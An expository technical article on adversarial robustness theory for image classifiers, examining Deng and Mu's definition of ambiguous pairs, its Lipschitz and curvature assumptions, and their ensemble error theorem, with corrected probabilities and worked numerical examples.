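# Ambiguous pairs in adversarial robustness theory: close examples with different labels and the limits they set on robust error

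## Robust error and the smoothness of classifiers

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep classifying inputs correctly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to them. Ordinary training does not produce it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a standard neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 93.81% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but none after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range. Defences have since recovered much, but far from all, of that loss, and theorists want to know how much of the remaining error any classifier could avoid.

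Close examples with different labels are part of what limits robust error. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) use the smoothness of a family of networks to define when two such examples form an *ambiguous pair*. They use this definition to argue that two networks together err less than one. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) work with *conflicting pairs*, which an attacker can turn into the same input.

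### Scores, attacks and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, so x has 3,072 numbers. For each class c, the classifier outputs a score f_c(x), the probability it assigns to c. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The predicted class, ŷ(x), is the one with the highest score.

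The 0-1 loss is 1 when the predicted class is wrong and 0 when it is right, regardless of confidence. In a two-class problem, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 for the true class both give a loss of 0. The average 0-1 loss over a dataset is the error rate. Deng and Mu define the loss so that a tie for the highest score counts as correct. Exact ties are rare in practice, but an argument that no classifier can succeed requires the stricter rule that a classifier predicts exactly one class.

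An adversarial example is an altered input that stays very close to an original of one class while the model assigns it to another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that any claim of robustness has to begin by stating which alterations the attacker may make. The usual way is to fix a budget ε, the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input, and a norm in which to measure that distance. Two norms dominate:

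- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square the change in each number, add up the squares and take the root.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single number, however many of the others change too.

Image files usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker raise or lower every one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models at the field's standard budgets, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing every number by the full ℓ∞ budget moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, well above the ℓ2 budget. With 0.5 in ℓ2, an attacker could shift a single number by half its range or shift all of them by a little over 2 steps each. A distance in one norm therefore can't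 be compared directly with a budget in the other, which matters for ambiguous pairs because Deng and Mu measure the closeness of examples in ℓ2 but limit their attacks in ℓ∞.

### Robust error

The neighbourhood of an example, B(x), is the set of all inputs that the attacker can produce from it. With a budget ε it contains every z whose distance from x is at most ε. Robust error is the expected worst case over that set:

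R(f) = E [ max over z in B(x) of 1(ŷ(z) ≠ y) ]

The expression 1(ŷ(z) ≠ y) is the 0-1 loss at an altered input z, where y is the label of the original input x. Its maximum over the neighbourhood is 1 if the classifier gets any z wrong, and 0 otherwise. The expectation E averages this maximum over examples drawn from the data, so on a finite test set R(f) is the share of examples on which the attacker can succeed. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(f). With a budget of zero, the neighbourhood contains only x, and robust error equals ordinary error. Increasing the budget cannot lower robust error.

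Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error, the mistakes a classifier makes without an attacker, and boundary error, the additional mistakes an attacker can induce. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary error, since nothing can change its answer, but on ten equally common classes it would be wrong 90% of the time. The difficulty is therefore in making a classifier both stable and accurate.

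The formula also assumes that the label stays the same when the image changes, which may not hold. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Some of the answers counted as errors at that budget are therefore ones a person would also give.

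Robust error is hard to measure exactly. A neighbourhood holds far too many inputs to check one by one, and computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for networks in general. Researchers instead run an attack algorithm, which searches the neighbourhood for an input that the classifier gets wrong. Because an attack can miss such inputs, the error it measures is at or below the true robust error, sometimes far below. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a different kind of search on several published defences and reduced their accuracy to nearly zero. Most current work reports results against AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks.

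### How fast a score can change

The Lipschitz constant L of a score limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between inputs. For every class c and any two inputs x and z,

|f_c(x) − f_c(z)| ≤ L × (distance between x and z).

If L = 0.5, two inputs at distance 0.4 have scores that differ by at most 0.2. Suppose one is a cat, the other is a dog, and these are the only classes. If the cat score is 0.6 on the cat, it can fall to 0.4 on the dog, which leaves a dog score of 0.6, and the classifier gets both right. If the cat score is 0.8 on the cat, it is still at least 0.6 on the dog, and the classifier gets the dog wrong. So a classifier with a small L can still separate two close examples, but not confidently.

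*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) states that, in general, two very close training points of different classes force a classifier with no training error to have a large Lipschitz constant near them. For the classifier's scores, this holds only if it must be right by some fixed margin. Under the 0-1 loss, scores of 0.501 and 0.499 are enough to classify both points correctly, and almost any slope allows a difference that small.

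A known Lipschitz constant also lets us certify robustness without running an attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses networks whose vector of logits (the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) moves no further in ℓ2 distance than the input does. The gap between two logits can then change by at most √2 times the attacker's budget. If the true class leads every other class by more than that, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. For the paper's budget of 36/255, the required lead is about 0.2. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy, which may be higher because an example can fail the test and still be safe.

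### Adversarial training and the shape of the loss

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over allowed changes δ of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log f_y(x), which grows as the score of the true class falls. It replaces the 0-1 loss, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. The inner maximum is the attack. The usual method, projected gradient descent, shifts every input number in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats; Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 each. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest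 attacks, and the best model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% against AutoAttack.

Adversarial training makes networks smoother. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a trained network, trained it a little longer on adversarial examples and compared the curvature of its loss around 100 test images before and after. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the input moves, and it dropped sharply. To find out whether this flattening was a cause of robustness or a by-product, they trained another network with a direct penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty alone produced most of the gain from adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 0.0% after normal training, 36.3% with the curvature penalty and 43.7% with adversarial training.

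A function can have low curvature and still have a large Lipschitz constant, since a surface can be both straight and steep. Deng and Mu need further assumptions about a network's weights to connect the two properties. Direct measurements suggest that low curvature and a small Lipschitz constant tend to occur together. Yang and colleagues searched around each CIFAR-10 test image for the steepest change in the network's outputs. The average was 425.71 for normal training and 26.23 for adversarial training. Neither number can serve as L in the inequality above, because both are averages over images, add up the changes in all ten outputs and come from a search that may miss the steepest direction. The sixteenfold difference is still large enough to take seriously as a comparison between the two networks.

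### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several base classifiers on the same input and merges their scores with a rule called a combiner. The average combiner takes the mean score for each class, and the max combiner takes the highest. Suppose that two base classifiers give the true class of a two-class problem scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so the first is confidently right and the second is narrowly wrong. The average combiner gives the true class 0.65 and the other class 0.35. The max combiner gives them 0.9 and 0.6, which no longer sum to 1 but still rank the true class first.

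If every base classifier's score has Lipschitz constant L, then so does their average. So does their maximum, because the larger of two numbers cannot change by more than the larger of the two changes. An ensemble can therefore gain by combining a confident right answer with a hesitant wrong one, but not by changing its scores faster than L allows.

The choice of combiner can substantially affect robust accuracy in practice. Deng and Mu tested ensembles of eight networks on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Ensembles trained with CLDL had 37.04% accuracy with averaging and 15.30% with the maximum, while those trained with DVERGE had 39.20% and 35.15%.

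### Bounds on error, and two ways to fail

The minimum robust error is the lowest that any classifier can reach, and results about it come as lower and upper bounds. A lower bound is a value that no classifier's robust error can go below. An upper bound is a value that the minimum can't exceed, and a single classifier that does at least this well is enough to prove it. The model with 75.28% robust accuracy in Bunzel's survey has a measured robust error of 24.72%, so the minimum for CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 is at most about a quarter, provided that AutoAttack misses few of the model's mistakes. This bound would hold whether the minimum is 20% or zero.

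An upper bound on the minimum robust error can be proved without training a classifier. Yang and colleagues prove that if examples of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some classifier has zero robust error at budget r. Such a classifier may still be hard to learn from data. Prach and Lampert construct problems in which one tiny input feature reveals the label and the large features determine it through an arbitrary rule. A perfectly robust classifier exists for each problem, and an accurate one is trivial to learn from the tiny feature. But an attacker can erase that feature, and a learner with too few examples cannot work out the rule. For any number of training examples, there is a family of such problems on which every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, which is barely better than chance. Limited data can therefore force a high robust error even when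 the minimum is zero.

Two close examples with different labels can make a classifier fail for two reasons, and the reason determines which classifiers a lower bound on robust error applies to. Take a cat at position 0 on a line and a dog at position 0.4. The first reason is that the classifier's scores may change too slowly, which limits only smooth classifiers that have to be confident. If the classifier must give each animal's true class a score of at least 0.7, the cat score has to fall from at least 0.7 to at most 0.3 between them. A Lipschitz constant of L = 0.5 allows a fall of only 0.2, while L = 1 allows the required 0.4. The second reason, which applies to every classifier, is that an attacker can make the two inputs identical. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can move both animals to position 0.2, where any classifier, however steep, gives a single answer that is wrong for one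 of them.

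## The definition of an ambiguous pair

When a network's scores change slowly, it cannot confidently separate two examples that lie very close together. Deng and Mu give a formula for how close is too close. Take a dataset D in which every example x_i has a label y_i from one of C classes. Under their Definition 4.3, two examples form an ambiguous pair if they meet both of these conditions:

y_i ≠ y_j

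‖x_i − x_j‖₂ ≤ 1 / ( J × B × √(C(λ̃² − ξ)) )

The labels must differ, and the ℓ2 distance between the inputs must not exceed the threshold on the right. The analyst chooses J, which must be greater than 2. The other constants describe a family of networks. λ̃ limits the curvature of their loss, B limits a matrix built from their weights and activation derivatives, and ξ is derived in the proof. The ambiguous pair set, A(D), contains every ambiguous pair in D.

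In the threshold, B√(C(λ̃² − ξ)) serves as a Lipschitz constant L for the scores, so no score can change by more than distance × L between the two inputs. The second condition is then distance ≤ 1/(J × L), which makes an ambiguous pair two examples with different labels between which no score can change by more than 1/J.

Consider again a cat at position 0 on a line and a dog at 0.4. With J = 3, the threshold is 0.67 for networks with L = 0.5 and 0.33 for networks with L = 1, so the two animals are an ambiguous pair only for the smoother networks, those with L = 0.5. Ambiguity in this sense doesn't depend on whether a person would find the images hard to label. It doesn't depend on the attacker's budget ε either, whereas two examples conflict when they lie within 2ε of each other in the attacker's norm.

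### What J controls

J sets both the allowed change in score, 1/J, and how confident a classifier has to be. Deng and Mu restrict their theorem to acceptable classifiers, whose correct answers on these examples have a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J. If the cat score is that high on the cat and can fall by at most 1/J, it is still at least 0.5 on the dog, so the classifier calls the dog a cat. With J = 3, the required score is 0.83 and the allowed change is 0.33. With J = 10, they are 0.6 and 0.1. A larger J therefore requires less confidence but closer examples. J has to exceed 2 because at J = 2 the required score would be 1, which the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities never quite reaches.

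Definition 4.3 does not include the confidence requirement, so a classifier with low confidence can still label both examples of an ambiguous pair correctly. If it gives each example's true class a score of s, the cat score must fall from s to at most 1 − s between the two animals, so s can be at most (1 + distance × L)/2. For a pair exactly at the threshold with J = 3, this limit is 0.67.

Deng and Mu adjust J so that A(D) is not empty, but some datasets don't allow this. J must be above 2, so the threshold is always below 1/(2L). If the separation of the data (the smallest distance between two examples with different labels) is 1/(2L) or more, no permitted J produces an ambiguous pair. For L = 0.5, this happens when all differently labelled examples are at least 1 apart.

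### The assumptions about the networks

The constants come from Assumption 4.2, which covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function to every resulting number. The last layer produces the logits, and softmax turns them into scores.

The assumption's first condition limits the curvature of the cross-entropy loss ℓ. Deng and Mu measure curvature between an input x and a shifted input x + δ as

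λ(x, δ) = ‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each input number. The loss uses the label of x at both points. The condition is that λ(x, δ) never exceeds λ̃.

Deng and Mu took this way of measuring curvature, which compares gradients a finite step apart, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The finite step is useful because many networks use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Their logits consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivative of a logit is zero almost everywhere, even if its slope changes many times within a short distance. Comparing gradients a finite step apart can detect those changes. But the gradient can jump at a kink, and dividing the same jump by ever shorter steps gives ever larger values. A ReLU network may therefore have no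 finite λ̃ that covers all inputs and all shifts. A finite λ̃ does exist if the condition only has to hold for shifts from one example to another in a finite dataset.

The second condition concerns how strongly the logits respond to the input. G is the matrix of derivatives of all C logits with respect to all input numbers. Deng and Mu form P = GGᵀ and factor it as MMᵀ. They assume that the norm of M is at most B₀ and that the norm of its pseudo-inverse M†, the matrix that undoes M as far as possible, is at most B. The norm of M is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the norm of M† is 1 divided by the smallest nonzero factor. So B₀ limits how strongly the logits can respond, while B, the only one of the two bounds that appears in the threshold, keeps them from responding too weakly.

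Deng and Mu consider both limits feasible because common practices such as weight regularization, which discourages large weights, keep the entries of P from growing too large. This is a good argument for B₀ but not for B, because if training halves every entry of M, the norm of M† doubles. A network in which some combination of logits barely changes with the input has a very large B and therefore a tiny threshold.

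### From curvature to a Lipschitz constant

Lemma 9.1 (Lemma 2.1 in the separate supplement) connects these conditions to the scores. For any inputs x and z and any class c,

|f_c(x) − f_c(z)| ≤ B√(C(λ̃² − ξ)) × ‖x − z‖₂

This is the Lipschitz inequality with L = B√(C(λ̃² − ξ)). Deng and Mu (2023) prove it in five steps in *Supplementary Material for Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. In the proof below, d is the distance between x and z, and Δ is the list of score changes f(x) − f(z).

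1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an input number is a weighted sum of the logits' slopes. The weight of each logit is its class's score, minus 1 if that class is the true one. The loss gradient can therefore change between x and z because the scores change or because the logits' slopes change.
2. The squared change in the gradient splits into two terms, T + S. T = ΔᵀPΔ is the squared change that would occur if the scores changed and the logits' slopes stayed as they are at x. S is the remainder. The curvature condition gives T + S ≤ λ̃²d².
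3. If S is at least ξd² for some constant ξ, then T ≤ (λ̃² − ξ)d².
4. T is also the squared length of MᵀΔ. Undoing M stretches a vector by at most B, so ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ B√T ≤ B√(λ̃² − ξ) × d.
5. The change in any single score is at most √C × ‖Δ‖₂, which gives the lemma.

The fourth step works only if M† recovers Δ completely, which it does whenever P is invertible. This rules out networks in which some combination of logits does not change with the input.

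The fifth step includes an unnecessary factor of √C. No single entry of a list can exceed the ℓ2 length of the whole list, so the change in one score is at most ‖Δ‖₂. Without the extra factor, the threshold for ten classes would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Definition 4.3 therefore leaves out many pairs to which the same argument applies, but the extra factor never causes it to include a pair wrongly.

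### What the choice of ξ assumes

The third step is the weakest. The remainder S can be negative, because a change in the logits' slopes can cancel the effect of a change in the scores. Deng and Mu reason that S must still have a lower bound, since T + S is a sum of squares and T cannot exceed a fixed number. They write this bound as ξd², which shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach each other, but their reasoning yields a bound that does not depend on d. If we know only that S ≥ −1, then ξ has to be −100 at a distance of 0.1 and −10,000 at a distance of 0.01. Using a single ξ for all distances requires assuming that any cancellation shrinks at least as fast as d².

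The limit B₀ can supply this, if it holds at every input. The logits then change by at most B₀d, and softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz, so ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ B₀d/2. Hence T ≤ B₀⁴d²/4, and ξ = −B₀⁴/4 is always low enough. However, ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ B₀d/2 is already a Lipschitz bound that does not use curvature, and with this ξ the lemma can never give a smaller L than the direct bound of B₀/2. The curvature condition helps only if we know more about S than Assumption 4.2 provides.

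Setting ξ = 0 assumes that changes in the logits' slopes never cancel changes in the scores on balance. This is exactly right if the logits are linear functions of the input, because their slopes are then constant and S is zero. Otherwise, it can fail badly. Suppose the loss for the label "cat" rises in a straight line from 0.2 at a cat to 1.2 at a dog one unit away. The curvature measured from the cat to the dog is then zero, and with ξ = 0 this would mean that the scores cannot change either. Yet the cat score, e^(−loss), falls from 0.82 to 0.30. The logits' slopes have changed in just the way that keeps the loss straight, so ξ has to be negative.

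This case matters because defences against adversarial attacks make a network's loss closer to linear in its input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a quadratic approximation of the loss to relate curvature to robustness. If the loss has gradient g and largest curvature ν, and must rise by c before the classifier makes a mistake, then the smallest ℓ2 change to the input that causes a mistake is at least c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³. Lower curvature raises this bound, but even at zero curvature it is only c/‖g‖, which is small when the gradient is large.

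### An illustrative threshold

Deng and Mu recorded a λ̃ of around 0.06 for networks they trained with ADP, an ensemble defence that rewards base classifiers for differing in their predictions. They give no value for B or ξ. With C = 10, λ̃ = 0.06 and assumed values of B = 1, ξ = 0 and J = 3, the Lipschitz constant is √(10 × 0.0036) ≈ 0.19, and the threshold is 1/(3 × 0.19) ≈ 1.76. The table changes one assumed value at a time, and all its thresholds are illustrative.

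| J | B | ξ | L | Threshold (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3.17 | 0.11 |

The threshold in the first row is too high for any real ten-class network, because B can't be chosen freely once λ̃ and ξ are fixed. A network that predicts more than one class has inputs at which two classes tie for the top score, each with a score of at least 0.1. At such an input the logits change at a rate of at least 1/B, so the softmax scores change by at least 0.1/B per unit of distance in some direction. The fourth step of the proof limits the rate of change of the scores to 0.06 × B when ξ = 0. Both bounds can hold only if B is at least √(0.1/0.06), or about 1.3, so the threshold with J = 3 is at most 1.36. If the two classes tie at nearly 0.5 each, B must be at least about 2.9 and the threshold is at most 0.61.

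The published numbers are not enough to list the ambiguous pairs of CIFAR-10, because plausible choices of B and ξ change the threshold by a factor of ten or more. The value of 0.06 is also uncertain as a limit. It comes from ensembles of ResNet-20s, which are convolutional networks and not the MLPs of Assumption 4.2, and measurements at sampled inputs can miss the places where curvature is highest. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) instead computes guaranteed upper bounds on curvature, and finds that they remain high for adversarially trained networks unless training also penalizes the bound. The bounds may be loose, or the worst curvature may really be high, but in either case adversarial training alone does not yield a provably small λ̃.

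One could skip curvature and put some other valid Lipschitz constant into the condition distance × L ≤ 1/J, but that isn't easy either. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) notes that computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a general network exactly is NP-complete. Researchers commonly multiply the constants of the individual layers instead, but for deep networks the product is usually far too large. Overestimating L shrinks the threshold and misses some ambiguous pairs, but underestimating it is worse because the condition then includes pairs that the networks can separate with confidence.

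### Why the labels must differ

One sentence in Deng and Mu's supplement contradicts their definition. After reporting the measured curvature, they write that a looser threshold allows an ambiguous pair of "two intra-class examples that are less close to each other", and therefore less challenging to classify. "Intra-class" would mean that both examples have the same label, but the definition requires y_i ≠ y_j. The introduction also describes the difficult pairs as close examples from different classes, and the supplement's toy example has labels 0 and 1. The word is most likely a slip for "inter-class".

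The proof of the ensemble theorem also depends on the labels being different. Its first case supposes that a classifier gets x_i right with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J for class y_i. By the lemma, the same class still scores at least 0.5 on x_j, so the classifier assigns x_j to class y_i. Deng and Mu count this as a mistake, which gives the pair an error of 1/2. (With only two classes, a score of exactly 0.5 would be a tie, which their loss counts as correct, but any higher score settles the matter.)

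Now suppose that both examples are cats. With J = 3, a cat score of 0.85 on the first guarantees at least 0.52 on the second. The lemma still holds and the classifier again predicts "cat" for both, but now both predictions are correct. The error is 0 instead of 1/2, so a correct answer on one example no longer implies a mistake on the other. Closeness between two examples of the same class does not force a smooth classifier to get either wrong, though it can affect learning in other ways.

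### Distance and difficulty

The rest of the sentence is still wrong after "intra-class" is changed to "inter-class". Deng and Mu infer that a smaller λ̃ loosens the threshold and so admits pairs that are easier to classify because they are further apart. This would follow if the networks, and therefore L, stayed the same. A more distant pair would then leave more room for the scores to change, which is why lowering J from 10 to 3 does admit easier pairs. But λ̃ is a property of the networks, and lowering it while B and ξ stay fixed also lowers L. The scores then change more slowly with distance, and the added distance only makes up for that.

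Two families of networks with J = 3, one with L = 0.38 and the other with L = 0.19, have thresholds of 0.88 and 1.76. Each family can change a score by at most 0.33 over its own threshold distance, so neither can give both examples in a pair at that distance a true-class score above 0.67. Over a distance of 0.88, the smoother family can change a score by only 0.17, so it cannot give both examples a true-class score above 0.58. Smoothing a family of networks therefore makes every existing ambiguous pair harder and adds pairs that used to lie beyond the threshold.

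Real networks can differ greatly in smoothness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that adversarial training and a penalty on steep gradients each reduced normalized curvature by more than three orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training. Normalized curvature is curvature divided by the size of the gradient, so it can't be used as λ̃ in the formula. Even a comparable drop in λ̃ might not raise the threshold by the same factor, because training that changes λ̃ usually changes B as well.

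For example, suppose all the first-layer weights of an MLP in Assumption 4.2 are halved. These MLPs have no constant terms, so the new network scores x exactly as the old one scored x/2. Its λ̃ is a quarter of the old value. Its logits respond half as strongly, so B doubles, and L falls to half its old value. The drop in λ̃ alone would quadruple the threshold, but because L also halves, the threshold only doubles. Any two differently labelled examples whose distance lies between the old and new thresholds become an ambiguous pair, even though the data hasn't changed.

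## What ambiguous pairs prove about ensembles

If a smooth network classifies one example of an ambiguous pair correctly and with high confidence, it misclassifies the other. A second network may do the reverse, and Deng and Mu prove that combining two networks lowers the expected error on such pairs. Their Theorem 4.1 still holds after its probabilities are corrected, but the result is narrow. A single network has to be confident, while an averaged ensemble lowers the error by being less confident, and no attacker alters the examples.

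### The theorem and its conditions

Let h, h⁰ and h¹ be networks from a family H that meets the smoothness conditions of Assumption 4.2. The ensemble h_e merges h⁰ and h¹ with the average or the max combiner. For an ambiguous pair a, let R(a, f) be the average 0-1 loss of a classifier f on the two examples, which can be 0, ½ or 1. Theorem 4.1 is the inequality

E_a E_{h⁰,h¹} [ R(a, h_e) ] < E_a E_h [ R(a, h) ]

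E_a averages over the pairs in A(D), and the other expectations average over networks drawn from H. The theorem compares these averages, so a particular ensemble can still do worse than a particular network.

All the networks must also be acceptable classifiers. Assumption 4.4 sets two conditions for every example x_i in every ambiguous pair, where x_j is the other example:

- Confidence condition: with a probability p of at least 42.5%, the network gets x_i right with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J, and wrongly assigns x_j to the same class with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J.
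- Spread condition: if the predicted class has a score of s, then every class other than the predicted one and the true one has a score of at most (1 − s)/(C − 1).

With J = 3, a network that classifies the cat correctly must give "cat" a score of at least 0.83 on the cat and at most 0.83 on the dog. The spread condition limits the scores of the classes other than "cat" and "dog". If a ten-class network labels the cat "dog" with a score of 0.73, each of the eight unrelated classes can have at most 0.03, which leaves at least 0.03 for "cat".

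### One network on one pair

Suppose that h gets x_i right. Then its score for the same class on x_j satisfies

h_{y_i}(x_j) ≥ h_{y_i}(x_i) − 1/J ≥ (0.5 + 1/J) − 1/J = 0.5

The first inequality follows from Lemma 2.1 in Deng and Mu's supplement, which limits the change in any score across an ambiguous pair to at most 1/J. The second follows from the confidence condition. The network therefore assigns x_j to class y_i as well, which is a mistake.

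A network can therefore be right about x_i only, about x_j only, or about neither, with errors of ½, ½ and 1. In their supplement, Deng and Mu write p for the chance that a network gets an example right. They give the outcome "neither" a probability of (1 − p)² and divide the rest equally, so that each of the other outcomes has a probability of p − p²/2. The expected error of one network is then

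½(p − p²/2) + ½(p − p²/2) + (1 − p)² = 1 − p + p²/2

### Two networks on one pair

With two networks, Deng and Mu distinguish five cases:

| What the networks get right | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Both are right about x_i | ½ |
| Both are right about x_j | ½ |
| h⁰ is right about x_i and h¹ about x_j | 0 |
| h¹ is right about x_i and h⁰ about x_j | 0 |
| Anything else | at most 1 |

If two networks classify the same example correctly, they also make the same mistake on the other, and combining them changes neither prediction. The gain comes from combining networks that are correct on different examples. Suppose h⁰ is correct on the cat and h¹ on the dog, again with J = 3. On the cat, h⁰ gives "cat" at least 0.83, and h¹ gives "dog" at most 0.83. The max combiner keeps the higher score, so "cat" wins. If these are the only two classes, "cat" also wins under the average combiner,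 because h⁰'s score for "cat" is at least as high as h¹'s score for "dog". (A tie counts as correct under Deng and Mu's loss.) The same argument applies to the dog with the networks' roles exchanged.

With more than two classes, the max combiner still needs only the confidence condition, but the average combiner also needs the spread condition. Averaging includes the small scores, so the argument requires h¹'s score for "cat" to be at least as high as h⁰'s score for "dog". The spread condition guarantees this, but it is stricter than it looks. When a network's prediction is correct, the other C − 1 classes share a total of 1 − s and none may have more than (1 − s)/(C − 1), so they must all have exactly the same score. A ten-class network that gives the cat a "cat" score of 0.91 would have to give every other class exactly 0.01.

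Real networks do not spread the probability outside their top class so evenly, especially near an example of another class, and averaging can then fail. Suppose that on the cat, h⁰ gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.15, while h¹ gives "dog" 0.83, "cat" 0.02 and the remaining 0.15 in equal parts to the other eight classes. The averages are 0.435 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", so the ensemble labels the cat a dog. For problems with many classes, the theorem is therefore realistic only for the max combiner.

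Deng and Mu give each of the first four cases a probability of (p − p²/2)². The expected error of the ensemble is then at most

(p − p²/2)² + 1 − 4(p − p²/2)² = 1 − 3p² + 3p³ − ¾p⁴

This falls below the single network's 1 − p + p²/2 once p exceeds about 0.423. Deng and Mu round this threshold up to 0.425, which gives the 42.5% in the confidence condition.

### Correcting the probabilities

The key step of the proof shows that a network never succeeds on both x_i and x_j. If the two successes were independent, they would occur together with probability p², so the value (1 − p)² for "neither", which assumes independence, is wrong.

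The following correction does not appear in the paper. Let p be the chance that a network gets x_i right, and also the chance that it gets x_j right. Because the two successes exclude each other, the network is right about exactly one example with a probability of 2p and about neither with a probability of 1 − 2p. So p cannot exceed ½. The expected error of one network is

½ × 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p

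For two networks drawn independently, each of the first four cases has a probability of p². The expected error of the ensemble is at most

½ × 2p² + (1 − 4p²) = 1 − 3p²

The ensemble has the lower expected error whenever p is above 1/3.

| p | Error of one network | Error of two networks, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.458 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

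The correction strengthens the theorem. At p = 0.425, Deng and Mu's formulas give nearly equal errors of 0.665 and 0.664, while the corrected values are 0.575 and 0.458. Networks also do not need to be right as often as the confidence condition requires.

The proof also assumes that the two networks are independent of each other, and the correction does not help with this assumption. At p = ½, every network is right about exactly one of the two examples. If both networks are right about the same example with probability t, the ensemble's expected error is t/2. This is 0.25 for independent networks, where t = ½, and 0.5 for networks that always agree, the same as for one network alone.

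The smoothness that makes a pair ambiguous may also make networks more likely to agree. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks with a cap on how far each layer could stretch its input. A tighter cap made each network more robust on its own, but attacks that fooled one network fooled the others more often. Their theoretical argument is that if both networks' losses have Lipschitz constant L, an attack with budget ε can widen the gap between the losses by at most 2Lε. This bound also holds for attacks that fool neither network, so the evidence that smoothness makes networks agree comes mainly from the measurements.

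The methods in *LOTOS* and *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) both train networks to differ. LOTOS penalizes corresponding layers of different networks for responding strongly to the same changes. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points against black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. Zhao and colleagues penalize high loss curvature and push the networks' gradients in different directions. Deng and Mu's proof instead gets different networks by drawing them independently.

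### The toy example

Deng and Mu illustrate the theorem with two points on a line, x_i = 0.3 with label 0 and x_j = 0.7 with label 1. The network h⁰ is good at the first point and h¹ at the second. Since there are two classes, the other class's score is 1 minus the score shown, whether for h⁰, h¹ or their average.

| Classifier | True-class score at 0.3 | True-class score at 0.7 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
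| h⁰ | 0.90 | 0.36 | ½ |
| h¹ | 0.37 | 0.89 | ½ |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Max | 0.90 (against 0.63) | 0.89 (against 0.64) | 0 |

The numbers fit the theorem's conditions with J = 3. Both correct answers score above 0.83, and both wrong answers score below it, at 0.64 and 0.63. The score of h⁰ for label 0 falls from 0.90 at the first point to 0.64 at the second, and this change of 0.26 is less than the permitted 0.33.

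The averaged score for label 0 falls from 0.635 to 0.375, also a change of 0.26. A single network with these scores would therefore be no steeper than h⁰ between the two points, and it would classify both correctly. Assumption 4.4 excludes it because its correct answers have scores below 0.83. Raising J does not help. For 0.625 to count as confident, J would have to be at least 8, but then a score could change by at most 0.125 across an ambiguous pair, and these two points would no longer be one.

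The scores from h⁰ alone are enough to separate the points, since its score for label 0 is higher at 0.3 than at 0.7. It would classify both correctly if it predicted label 0 only for scores above 0.77 instead of 0.5. The ensemble does better here because the two networks favor opposite labels and averaging cancels these biases. This is a real advantage over a single biased network, but an ensemble isn't the only way to avoid the bias, since a single network can also be unbiased.

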